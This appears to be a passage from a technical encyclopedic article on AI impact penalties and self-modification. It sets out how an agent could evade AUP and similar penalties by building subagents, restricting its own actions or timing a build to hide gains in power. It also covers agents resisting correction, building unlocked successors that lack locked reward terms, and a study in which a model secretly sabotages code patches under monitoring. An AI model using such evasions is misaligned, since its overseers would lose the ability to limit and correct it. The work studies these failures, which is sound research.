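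When gains are penalised, the maker benefits from a subagent it does not control, because an order that the subagent would obey adds to what the maker could attain. It benefits from a subagent it does control when losses are penalised. Armstrong illustrates this second case with a map where the maker starts 15 squares from the red button and must give its only legs to the subagent. If γ is 0.9, the maker's attainable utility for pressing the button starts at 0.21. This falls to 0 if the subagent then ignores its maker and stays off the button. It also falls to 0 after the subagent presses the button, since the button gives its reward only once. The maker can keep its attainable utility up by making an obedient subagent that it could order onto the red button, but actually orders to walk past to the blue one.

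Under the full AUP penalty, the maker needs partial control of the subagent. Suppose the maker starts eight squares from the red button, so its baseline value is 0.43, and again gives away its only legs. The subagent must promise to go to the red button in exactly eight turns if its maker orders it to. If it is three squares away, it will wait five turns first. The pair could attain 0.73 if the subagent went straight there, but the maker can attain only 0.43, which equals its baseline, so the penalty is 0.

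Armstrong gives a general recipe. The subagent disables its maker, with the maker's help, until the maker can only do nothing or ask the subagent to increase its reward for one of the auxiliary goals. Two conditions have to hold for each goal:

- As long as the maker does nothing, its expected reward for the goal stays at or below the baseline value.
- If the maker asked, the subagent could raise the expected reward to at least the baseline value.

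A subagent that satisfies both conditions can promise to answer any request by raising the reward to exactly the baseline value. The maker never sends a request, and its penalty is zero however powerful the subagent becomes. In the extreme case, the maker sits in a box inside the subagent, which has promised to obey orders the maker will never give. Armstrong remarks that this subagent is really the original agent with fewer restrictions.

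The inequalities are proved, but the recipe works only if the subagent can meet both conditions for every auxiliary goal. The first condition restricts the subagent's actions much as twenty billion questions would, but Armstrong and Levinstein wanted variables that would change as soon as an AI began to expand its power. AUP's auxiliary goals don't necessarily have this property. Randomly drawn goals, for instance, might show no notable change until the subagent was already powerful enough to control them directly.

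### Relative reachability, AUP and twenty billion questions

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) summarises how the three measures fare. The table adds the stepwise baseline, under which a subagent defeats all three.

| Measure | What raises the penalty | Can the agent build a subagent without much penalty? | Does the subagent defeat the penalty under the inaction baseline? | Under the stepwise baseline? |
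|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Losses in the agent's abilities | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP | Gains and losses in the agent's abilities | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

Twenty billion questions does not stop an agent from building a subagent, since building one need not change any of the variables. But if the subagent later moves prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, the penalty is the same as if the agent had done it itself. An agent might still want to build a subagent somewhere too remote to affect the variables, but this is not a new problem, because the agent would have the same reason to go there itself.

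Another limit of the measure, which Armstrong and Levinstein note, is that an AI powerful enough to control the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked. They intended the penalty to take effect before the AI made sweeping changes, and hoped that using very many diverse variables would make it impossible for the AI to gain great power without disturbing some of them.

Relative reachability fares better than AUP because its f penalizes the agent for losing abilities, and the inequality for losses shows that a subagent can't help the agent evade that penalty. But the penalty is a weak constraint on a powerful agent. An agent that could rebuild any vase could smash every vase in the building and still be able to reach the states with whole vases. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that a sufficiently powerful agent can have a large impact while remaining able to reach its goals.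 Since a subagent lets its maker gain power, it weakens relative reachability indirectly. They expect gains in power to weaken twenty billion questions less.

Armstrong thinks the result undermines the purpose of AUP more than that of relative reachability, although the two differ formally only in f. AUP was meant to limit power, and a subagent mostly removes that limit. A commenter on the summary argued that the agent and subagent together have more power than either penalty measures, but that this matters in practice only for AUP, because it is supposed to keep power low.

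Designers could give AUP the same protection by making it count only losses of ability. But Turner and colleagues included gains so that it would penalise an agent that hides to avoid shutdown. A version that counted only losses would be robust to subagents because it would no longer penalise gains in power.

Naiff and Goel restate Armstrong's conclusion as a rule about incentives. By creating subagents, an agent can bypass a penalty on gaining abilities, but not a penalty on losing them. They explain that this is because such penalties cover the agent's own states and actions but not the subagent's. They add that the subagent must not be under its maker's control when it begins to act, since its actions would then count as the maker's. This condition is right for a penalty on gains, but the example with the legs shows that a penalty on losses can require the opposite.

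Their review also notes that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building anything, and compares this with the problem of keeping an AI confined when it can talk to people. A persuaded human fits Armstrong's formulas as well as a robot does, because σ can describe how anyone responds to the maker. The argument therefore applies even to an agent that lacks the tools and materials to build a robot.

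Naiff and Goel also write that whether the agent creates a subagent is irrelevant to the "twenty billion questions" approach. This is true under the inaction baseline, but not under the stepwise baseline.

### Evasion without a subagent

Armstrong came to see subagents as one case of a wider problem. A penalty on an agent's abilities depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting itself. The restriction may be physical or part of its program. A subagent is a convenient way to impose the restriction, because the agent can adjust the subagent's behaviour very finely.

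His example returns to the button world, where a penalty on gains keeps the robot out of the short corridor. Suppose the robot can make itself unable to turn while walking. It can then take the short corridor past the red button without being able to step onto the button. Its attainable utility for the red button never rises, so it incurs no penalty, and it reaches the blue button in nine turns instead of 28.

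The robot gives up nothing it wanted, since it never intended to press the red button. It has turned a rule against being able to press the button into a rule against pressing it, as the subagent did. A penalty on lost abilities would complicate this, because a robot that can't turn has lost one. A measure such as twenty billion questions gives the robot no reason to restrict itself like this, since the formula doesn't include its abilities.

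#### Paying to have fewer choices

In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong calls an agent *time-inconsistent* if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. Such an agent in effect disagrees with its future self. Someone who understood this could repeatedly take reward from it and give it nothing of value in return.

The example uses the stepwise baseline and a robot that starts seven squares from a red button. A blue button gives it a reward of r. The direct route to the blue button takes eight turns and passes within three squares of the red one, while a long route takes 46 turns and goes up to 30 squares away from it. Pressing the red button is the only auxiliary goal, with a reward of p. The total scores are:

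- Direct route: rγ⁸ − 2p(γ³ − γ⁷)
- Long route: rγ⁴⁶ − 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰)

The penalties contain a factor of 2 because the robot incurs them both for approaching the red button and for moving away from it, in either order.

Now let the robot block itself, at no direct cost, from moving south for n turns, where n is more than 30. It could then reach the red button only by walking to the squares above it, waiting for the block to end and taking three steps south. The block changes its attainable utility once, from pγ⁷ to pγⁿ⁺³. After that, walking to the blue button makes no difference to how soon it could press the red one, so the walk incurs no penalty. The total score is

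rγ⁸ − p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³)

If r is 2, p is 1, γ is 0.9 and n is 31, the direct route scores 0.36, the long route −0.86 and the block 0.41. The robot would therefore give up as much as 0.05 of its score to be able to stop itself from going south.

Armstrong writes that the block scores higher than either route, but this depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.996, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, a block of 31 turns incurs a penalty of 0.10 and the direct route incurs 0.03, so the robot would do better to walk it. A shorter block would incur a smaller penalty, so the incentive remains, but its size depends on details such as the discount factor and the block's length.

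The other baselines give the robot a similar incentive. Under the inaction or starting-state baseline, its penalty when it is d squares from the red button is p|γ⁷ − γᵈ|. It would gain by making itself permanently unable to reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

People usually restrict their own future choices to prevent something they would otherwise do, as when a smoker throws away the cigarettes, but the robot rules out a move it would never have made. A commenter on the post thought that solving this problem would bring researchers much closer to dealing with subagents. The same discussion includes a more favourable view of self-restriction, which is that an agent might respond to the penalty by gaining power in one narrow area instead of in general. Designers would sometimes want that.

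#### Where the inconsistency comes from

Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) traces the inconsistency to the penalty's maximum over the agent's own policies, rather than to the stepwise baseline resetting every turn. Removing an action changes that maximum, and so changes the penalty in a state that is otherwise the same. If a penalty does not depend on the agent's available actions, it is a function of the present state under the inaction baseline, and of the present and previous states under the stepwise baseline. Both are ordinary reward functions, and an agent maximising either one has no reason to give up reward to restrict its own choices.

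Armstrong then qualifies the result, because the distinction between actions and states depends partly on how the designer describes them. A designer could say that the robot has entered a state where going south has the same effect as doing nothing, rather than that it has lost the action "go south". The set of actions then stays constant and the robot counts as time-consistent, but it still puts itself into that state for the same reason as before.

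A reader questioned whether it makes sense to treat self-restriction as free. If an agent can break its own legs but the designers' model of its actions doesn't include this, the model is wrong, which is a separate fault from a badly chosen penalty. The reader also suggested that evasion depends on what calculates the penalty. If an external system assumed that the robot could still take all its original actions, a block in the robot's own program wouldn't change the result. Broken legs are harder to handle, because a system that ignored them would be calculating the abilities of a robot that no longer existed.

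## A repaired penalty and the objection it did not meet

In 2020 Alex Turner, who led the original work on AUP, proposed a version of the penalty meant to rule out tricks like Armstrong's. This version removes one reason to build a subagent, but Armstrong found another way for the maker to avoid the penalty.

### Penalising the agent's own goal

Turner began with an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The agent's attainable utility for this goal seems a good proxy for its power, since gathering resources and avoiding shutdown both improve its chances of staying on. But a very capable agent could build a machine that, like Armstrong's subagent, holds this attainable utility steady while the agent gains power for its real goal.

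The trick costs the agent nothing, because it has no interest in the auxiliary goal. Turner therefore made the agent's primary reward, R, the auxiliary goal as well. The penalty becomes

λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

where Q is now the attainable utility for R. Turner's reasoning was that agents seek power in order to achieve their own goals, so an agent that incurs a penalty for becoming better at R has no motive to seek it. And it can't become better at R while its measured ability to obtain R stays the same.

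The agent maximises its penalised reward, though, not R. Turner considered whether its prospects for penalised reward could soar while its attainable R stayed flat, and ruled this out with an inequality:

V_R(s) ≥ V_AUP(s)

The left side is the highest expected R the agent can attain from state s, and the right side is the highest expected penalised reward. A penalty never adds reward, so every policy earns at least as much R as penalised reward, and the maximum R is therefore at least as high as the maximum penalised reward. If the maximum R is 0.43, the agent can't expect more than 0.43 in penalised reward, whatever it builds. The maximum penalised reward could still rise to 0.43 from a lower figure. Turner mentioned this but did not think it a serious problem.

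In the button world, the subagent went to the blue button while holding its maker's attainable utility for the red button steady. When the reward and the penalty both come from the blue button, a subagent that keeps the maker's attainable R low also keeps the maker from achieving its goal. Turner asked why the maker would build such a subagent. It might use one to smooth out small fluctuations that incur minor penalties, but he expected it to have easier ways to do that.

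A commenter replied that both terms in the penalty concern the maker's actions. The subagent could cripple its maker until every action the maker could take, including doing nothing, had the same result, and then pursue R as hard as it could. The inequality would still hold, but attainable R would be high whatever the maker did, so the bound would not limit anything.

### The later changes to the formula

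Turner made three more changes. One was to leave the present step's reward out of the penalty and compare only what the agent could attain from the next state onwards. Q(s, a) includes that reward, so the penalty would otherwise count any reward the agent earned as a gain in power. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that immediate reward no longer incurs a penalty, so this change is safe only if it is safe for the agent to maximise R one step at a time.

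The second change was to the scale. Dividing by Q(s, ∅) makes the penalty smaller as the agent grows more powerful. Turner thought an agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 of its possible reward by being more useful to its designers, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power away from people. He replaced Q(s, ∅) with what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. If that loss is zero, the agent does nothing.

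Finally, he stopped penalising decreases. Cautious plans often leave the agent less able to obtain R, and there is no reason to discourage them. The finished penalty is

λ max(0, E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)]) / (V_R(s) − Q(s, ∅))

where s′ is the state after the agent's action and s″ is the state after doing nothing.

The warehouse robot is again three steps from its reward of 10, with γ at 0.9. A step towards the dock takes it to a square worth 9, while waiting leaves it on a square worth 8.1, a difference of 0.9. Waiting would lower its prospects from 8.1 to 7.29, so the denominator is 0.81 and the penalty is 0.9λ/0.81, or 1.11λ. The second step incurs the same penalty. The third incurs none, because nothing is left to attain once the robot has collected the reward. After discounting, the walk is worth 8.1 − 2.11λ, so the robot walks straight to the dock if λ is below 3.84 and never moves if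 λ is above it.

The factor of 1.11 is 1/γ. Every step of the best plan for R incurs this penalty, however small the gain in power, if neither the step nor waiting brings immediate reward.

Turner tried the new formula in the gridworld where an agent can disable its off-switch. With the original formula, the agent disables the switch and completes the level when λ is at most 1. Completing the level earns a reward of 1, but it also ends all the agent's auxiliary prospects, which brings the only substantial penalty, about λ. The new formula penalizes the best plan for completing the level but not the completion itself, and the agent resists correction only when λ is at most 0.125.

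Designers could therefore get the agent to accept shutdown with an eighth of the weight. That is an improvement on one test, but a robot that never moves would also accept shutdown. Turner left open whether the formula would favour mild, useful plans in richer environments.

### Armstrong's timing argument

Armstrong's reply, which Turner published with the proposal, starts from the stepwise baseline. Under that baseline, a maker incurs no penalty for doing nothing once its subagent exists. It could incur a penalty only while building the subagent, and only if continuing to build looks better for R than pausing for a turn. Turner credits a reader called Ofer with noticing the problem first.

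Suppose building the subagent takes N turns and is close to the best plan for R. The maker programs the subagent to behave differently depending on when it is finished. If the subagent is finished in N turns, it restrains its maker for one turn and then maximises R. If it is finished in N + 1 turns, it maximises R straight away. In the table's example, N is 5 and the finished subagent needs three turns to reach a button that gives the reward.

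| Turn | The maker never pauses | The maker pauses on turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Maker builds | Maker builds |
| 3 | Maker builds | Maker does nothing |
| 4 | Maker builds | Maker builds |
| 5 | Maker finishes the subagent | Maker builds |
| 6 | Subagent restrains its maker | Maker finishes the subagent |
| 7–8 | Subagent walks to the button | Subagent walks to the button |
| 9 | Subagent presses the button | Subagent presses the button |

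The reward arrives on turn 9 in both cases and is worth 0.39. This also holds if the maker pauses on any other building turn, so its attainable R is the same at every step whether it continues or pauses, and it never appears to gain power by building. The maker gives up one turn to hide the advantage of building. Without the turn of restraint, an uninterrupted build would bring the reward on turn 8, worth 0.43, and the penalty would register the advantage over pausing.

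This also answers Turner's question about the maker's motive. The subagent only has to make the maker's next building step look no better than a pause. After that, it can obtain as much R as it likes.

The timing trick can fail under the rescaled formula. If building is exactly the best plan for R, a free pause makes the denominator zero as well, and under Turner's rule the maker then does nothing. It would use up its one free pause, and every later building step would incur the usual penalty of λ/γ. The trick avoids this problem with the earlier denominator, but with the final formula it works only while some other plan for R is slightly better than building, so that pausing still loses some reward. Armstrong's assumption that building is merely close to optimal allows for such a plan, but the plan would have to remain available throughout the construction.

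Turner accepted that the problem had survived all his changes, and he basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions. But he did not think the problem was necessarily fatal. He wrote that critics had declared AUP finished before, and each time the fault had turned out to be a fixable design choice. Armstrong answered that the history of impact measures supported the opposite conclusion, since people kept proposing measures and he kept finding ways to break them. In the same discussion, Turner said he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution, and that nobody should put the formula into a highly capable AI.

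One proposed fix was to compare the maker's action with a random action instead of with doing nothing. The maker could then no longer cancel its penalty just by doing nothing. The commenter who suggested this also saw that the maker could get around it by arranging for most of its possible actions to set the subagent to work on R. A random action would then be no worse for R than a deliberate one.

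### Objections to using the agent's own goal

Other researchers doubted that the new penalty measured the right thing, even apart from subagents. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, objected that Turner had tested it only in the off-switch gridworld. She suspected that an agent with the same goal on both sides of the formula would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ, as the warehouse robot does. She suggested a test in which an agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. At some value of λ, a good penalty should make the agent put the strawberry on the plate without taking over the world, instead of only switching it between takeover and doing nothing.

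She also argued that the new penalty can't prevent side effects even in principle. Her example is an AI that earns reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. If a virus escapes and causes a pandemic, the AI incurs no penalty because it is no better at designing viruses than before, though it would incur one for reading a biology textbook.

An experiment by Turner and two colleagues supports part of this criticism. They used the agent's primary reward as AUP's auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a set of game levels in which an agent adds or removes patterns of cells and should leave green cells alone. The agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as one trained with no penalty, because changes in its attainable reward did not correlate with side effects. The experiment tested the change of goal and not the rescaled formula, but rescaling adds no information about the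 green cells.

Turner defended the proposal by saying it addressed a different danger. He conjectured that catastrophes come mainly from agents seeking power for their own ends, and thought a very intelligent system would avoid small, visible damage while people had power over it. SafeLife contains nobody to take power from. Krakovna was not convinced that catastrophes require power-seeking, since pandemics and accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone trying to take over the world.

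Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned the idea behind the formula. Limiting an AI's ability to pursue its own goal protects people's ability to pursue theirs only if both depend on how much power the AI has. Shah doubted that the penalty would keep that power low unless it stopped the AI from doing anything. He also did not know what it meant to optimise for a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner gave the example of a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but may not increase production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make staff work longer hours or switch to steel with fewer defects, and could not say which of these would count as increasing capacity.

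A commenter raised a separate objection to the new denominator. It is large whenever the best available action is much better than doing nothing, which reduces the penalty for other gains in power on that turn. The commenter worried that an agent would arrange for such turns, giving up some of its long-term prospects to seize a great deal of power at a reduced penalty.

Turner later conceded much of this. In a discussion of whether the formula would let an AI make even one paperclip, he agreed that it penalises an agent for moving towards its objective, and called this weird. He had come to prefer penalising an agent's average gain across many goals to penalising its gain on its own goal. This change removes the odd incentives but brings back the auxiliary goals that a subagent can hold steady.

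### AUP in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has kept AUP's comparison with a safe action but not always its measure of ability. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a group of overseers scores each action an agent proposes. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, with the overseers' scores in place of Q-values and a conservative action a₀, such as deferring, in place of doing nothing. The scores may come from language models, simple rules or Q-functions. The penalty is agent-relative only if the designer chooses scores that measure what the agent could attain. The paper uses such scores in one gridworld to compare its method with AUP, but the agent there can only move or stay still, so it cannot build a subagent.

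Its main experiment uses a different kind of score. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software problems, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, the system chose a sabotaged patch for 5.0% of the problems and solved 14.3% of them. Always choosing the most thorough patch meant choosing a sabotaged one for 55.0% of the problems and solving 29.0% of them.

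Overseers like these have an advantage over AUP because they read the proposed action itself. A reviewer could object to a patch that launches a second agent even if the patch leaves the first agent's abilities unchanged. But the paper does not address subagents, and its guarantee depends on assumptions that a subagent could violate.

One condition is that every action other than a₀ has a positive penalty. The weight λ needed to prevent harmful actions is at most B/κ, where B is the largest utility advantage of any action over a₀ and κ is the smallest penalty for any harmful action. If B is 0.5 and κ is 2, a λ of 0.25 is enough. If κ is 0.01, λ may have to be 50. Armstrong's maker chooses building steps that have zero penalty when the scores are Q-functions, and in that case no value of λ is enough.

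The guarantee also assumes that a₀ causes no harm. Once a subagent is running, its maker can choose a₀ on every turn and incur no penalty while the subagent does damage. If the system detects the damage, it will raise λ, but this only makes the maker more passive. The paper also acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Releasing a powerful subagent might take only one harmful action, which would hardly affect the average.

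*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an AUP penalty as one of several separate utility terms. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) departs further from the agent-relative form. It notes that AUP protects the agent's own options, and instead constrains harm to the recipient of the agent's care. By Armstrong's reasoning, a subagent could not evade such a constraint merely by being a separate machine, as long as the agent's predictions of harm include the subagent's actions.

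## Whether an agent with a locked reward wants an unlocked successor

A lock does not change an agent's motives, so whether the agent would build an unlocked successor depends on what it already values. The best-known argument on the subject implies that most agents would not build one.

### Goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent chooses actions by how well the results serve its current goal. Changing that goal would make the agent work towards something else from then on, which is nearly always bad for the current goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist changes its goal to burning them.

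Omohundro's talk also considers two ways to stop an AI from improving its own code, which are to put up barriers in the operating system or to give the AI a revulsion to changing itself. He expected both to fail because the AI will treat any barrier to a change that serves its goals as a problem to solve. One solution is to build "proxy agents" that do the modified computations it cannot do itself.

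Such a proxy resembles an unlocked successor, but Omohundro's AI would build it to get better algorithms for the goal it already has, and would want the proxy to pursue that goal too. By the same reasoning, an AI that cannot change its goal has no use for a proxy with a different goal, because it never wanted its goal to change.

Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for every moment its stored utility function is zero. If storage is scarce, an agent might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent can make its threats credible by adding a taste for retribution to its utility function and showing the change to its opponent. So if designers lock a term that forbids retaliation,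 the agent may do better in a dispute by handing the dispute to a successor that lacks the term.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent foresees how changing its goal would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current goal. In a 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues proved what happens when either assumption fails.

Let h be everything that has happened so far, and h′ the same history one step later. The agent now has utility function u and policy π, and its action installs u⁺ and π⁺ for the next step, which may be the same as before. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The paper compares three ways of calculating the value of an action:

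- Hedonistic agent: Q(h, a) = E[u⁺(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Ignorant agent: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]
- Realistic agent: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π⁺)]

In each line, V is the value of continuing from h′, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent judges the whole future by its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its changed self will choose the actions.

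Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives after each move, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Because of a bug, the agent can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

The paper gives no figures, but suppose good play brings an average reward of 0.6 per move, careless play brings 0.1, and γ is 0.9. The agent can send the command together with a good move.

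| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command because it expects a utility of 1 at every step afterwards, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10. No utility exceeds 1, so no policy can have a higher value, and installing the constant function is always optimal. This is essentially the proof of Theorem 14. From then on, the agent can play any moves. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, and such an agent could be hard to stop. The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its changed behaviour, so better foresight would not help.

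The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Theorem 15 compares two policies that differ only in one self-modification. In the model, neither the environment's responses nor the utilities depend directly on modifications. The ignorant agent also predicts that its old policy will keep choosing its actions, so it predicts the same future in both cases and gives the two policies the same value. It could therefore ruin its own program by accident.

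The realistic agent refuses. It sees that a version of itself with guaranteed maximum utility would have no reason to play well, so it expects 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each move after that. Theorem 16 states the general result that if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic rule, every later policy it installs will choose equally well by the original utility function.

The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the new policy's expected value. The agent can avoid the loss by taking the same outward action and keeping its original policy, so an optimal agent doesn't install the flawed one. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

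Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, but only in situations that actually arise. It also allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same choices with less computation. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend this design and call it current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

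### A lock on the whole goal

Locking the entire utility function of a realistic agent is redundant as a guard against self-modification, since the agent would have kept the function anyway.

Theorem 16 concerns an agent that changes itself. Everitt and colleagues did not model an agent that builds a second machine without changing itself, but the reasoning seems to carry over. A realistic agent judges building a machine as it judges any other action, by the results according to its present utility function. A machine with a different goal would usually serve that function less well than one with the same goal, so the agent would rather build one that shares its goal, even though the lock does not extend to successors.

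This conclusion is about how the successor behaves, and a successor can behave well without the locked component. For example, the controller for a conveyor belt in a hall where nobody works needs no injury term, so a realistic agent might leave it out to save effort.

The answer can also depend on the resources needed to build the successor. The proof of Theorem 16 relies on the agent always being able to keep its current policy, which takes no extra resources, whereas building a new machine does. For example, building a faithful copy might use up 10 units of value, while building a simpler machine without the locked component uses up 2 but serves the goal worse by 5. The simpler machine is then the better choice, with a total loss of 7 instead of 10. An agent that fully shares the locked goal might therefore build an unlocked successor because it takes fewer resources to build.

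Everitt and colleagues also list ways a realistic agent can conflict with its designers. If its utility function contains a mistake, it will resist correction. If it is supposed to learn its utility function from people, it will want to stop learning, because a later version of itself with different values would serve its present values less well. If it is supposed to explore, it may want to stop that too, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. Designers might respond by locking the learning process so the agent can't stop it. The agent would then have a clear motive to build a successor that doesn't learn, because that successor would serve its present values better.

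### A locked term in a mixed goal

Designers may lock only one term of a reward, such as the injury term in the warehouse. The program may get less shipping reward because the injury term makes it careful.

Suppose the program works carefully, ships 100 orders a day and injures nobody. A second controller without the injury term would ship 120 orders and cause injuries that the term would count as a loss of 30. Building the controller would lower the program's reward by 5. If the injury term covers every injury in the warehouse, the expected reward from building the controller is 120 − 30 − 5 = 85, which is less than the 100 from working alone, so the program does better to work alone. If the term covers only injuries that the program's own actions directly cause, the expected reward is 120 − 5 = 115, so the program builds the controller.

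In general, let g be the gain on the rest of the goal, c the cost of building, and ℓ the loss that the maker's own locked term will register. The maker gains from an unlocked successor only if

g > c + ℓ

The wording of the locked term determines ℓ. A term about the state of the world registers harm whoever causes it. A successor that shared the maker's whole goal could then choose any plan open to a successor without the injury term, and it would choose at least as well by the maker's standard. An equally capable unlocked successor could be preferable only because it was cheaper. An agent-relative term may register nothing when a successor causes the harm, and ℓ is then zero. A rule against working at night leaves the same gap if it covers only the agent's own work. (Koen Holtman's simulations test a protected component that concerns shutdown.)

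The timing of the lock can also matter. Self-Aware Systems suggests that a criminal AI might agree to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid incarceration. Before it accepts the terms, its utility function still lacks them, so it has a motive to build and release an agent without them first. Once it has the terms, it would want to stop that agent if they cover all law-breaking. Adding a lock to a working system could create the same temporary motive if the system learns of the plan in advance.

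### Pleasure in a copy

An agent might value its own reward states, as a person might value pleasure. The hedonistic agent comes close to this because it judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. If designers lock that function, the agent can no longer raise its utility by rewriting the function, but an unlocked copy could still raise its own utility that way. The question is whether the original agent would value the copy's pleasure.

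Suppose the copy's pleasure would be 100, building the copy would reduce the parent's own pleasure by 4, and the parent values the copy's pleasure w times as much as its own. The parent gains 100w − 4 by building the copy, so it builds it only if w exceeds 0.04. A parent that cares only about its own states has w = 0 and never builds one.

The threshold is low only because the parent gives up little to build the copy in this example. If it had to give up 60, w would have to exceed 0.6. But a parent may well give up little to run a duplicate of a program, compared with the pleasure the duplicate could experience. It then builds the copy even if it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the copy's pleasure would be its own, and weights that pleasure accordingly.

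A parent could also have a high w because it values pleasure wherever it occurs. Such a parent would have no particular reason to copy itself, since any machine capable of pleasure would serve as well. With a w of 1, it would gain 96 from each machine that cost as much as the copy and felt as much pleasure, and it would keep building them until its resources ran out.

#### Parfit on duplication

Philosophers have long discussed whether a person should regard a duplicate's future as their own. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars, and then a newer machine that leaves the original alive. The original and the replica are two people, so they cannot both be identical to the one traveller who entered.

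Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits, and one person can have it with two later people. An agent that accepted this view would have about as much reason to care about a future copy as about its own later self, and its w would be close to 1.

The unlocked copy is not an exact replica, though, because it lacks the locked term. Parfit held that psychological connections come in degrees. The copy would keep nearly all of its connections to the parent if the missing term was minor, but it might keep far fewer if that term had shaped most of the parent's decisions. An agent that identified itself with its original hardware would reject the whole argument and keep w at 0.

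#### Orseau's copied and teleported agents

For an artificial agent, w may depend on how its designers wrote its value function. In *The Multi-Slot Framework*, Orseau (2014) asked which future observations, and so which rewards, an agent counts as its own. In this model, each agent occupies a slot, such as a robot body, and the environment can delete an agent or copy it into another slot. A slot-centred agent counts only the rewards that arrive in its present slot. A copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the rewards of all its direct copies. Orseau offers two readings of the equal weights. Either the agent cares about all its copies, or it expects to become one of them and doesn't know which.

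In one thought experiment, the agent receives R′ for staying and R for letting the environment move its whole program to another body. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is larger than R′, while the slot-centred agent never moves, however large R is.

Another version first copies the agent. The copy receives R in the new body, while the original receives nothing and disappears one step later. The copy-centred agent now accepts only if

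R > R′ (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

The bound comes from comparing two policies, staying forever and copying every time. Staying forever is worth R′/(1 − γ). Each time the agent copies itself, it gives half its weight to the copy, which receives R and can copy itself again, and half to the original, which receives nothing and lasts only one more step. The value of copying every time is therefore V = ½(R + γV), so V = R/(2 − γ). With γ at 0.9, copying is worth more than staying only if R is more than 11 times as large as R′.

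Equal weighting would also change the pleasure example, because the copy-centred agent averages its own pleasure with its copies' instead of adding them. If the parent's pleasure is 10, building the copy leaves the parent with 6 and gives the copy 100. The average is 53, so the parent builds it. If the parent starts at 98, the average after building is 97, so it doesn't build the copy. A locked agent whose pleasure is already high would have little reason to build an unlocked copy under this rule. Under the additive rule, the parent's starting pleasure doesn't affect the decision.

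Orseau also considered agents that must learn how their world works. AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn to predict any computable environment, accepts both kinds of teleportation whenever R is larger than R′. It never expects to be the deleted original, because an agent that looks back over its own history always finds that it survived.

A learning version of the slot-centred agent cannot tell which slot it is in. When copying itself and staying bring the same reward, it keeps choosing the one it has always had to do, provided this has gone on for long enough. Orseau compares this with a person who has gone to sleep in a grey room on 1,000 nights. Each night a machine duplicates the sleeper, one duplicate dies painlessly in a red room, and the other wakes up in a blue one. The person remembers waking only in blue rooms and may feel confident about the next night. An AI system whose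 operators regularly move it between servers might also come to treat copies as its own future, even if nobody had designed it to.

These results concern exact copies that don't interact, so they don't settle how an agent would regard an edited copy. The answer could depend on which of Orseau's possible rules the agent follows. If it counts every agent with a common ancestor, it would include an unlocked copy, but if it counts only those with the same memory content, it would exclude that copy, provided the locked component is part of that content.

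### Control of the inputs

An agent can also leave the locked reward function alone and change its inputs. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat changes to the function and changes to its inputs as separate problems, and a lock on the function addresses only the first.

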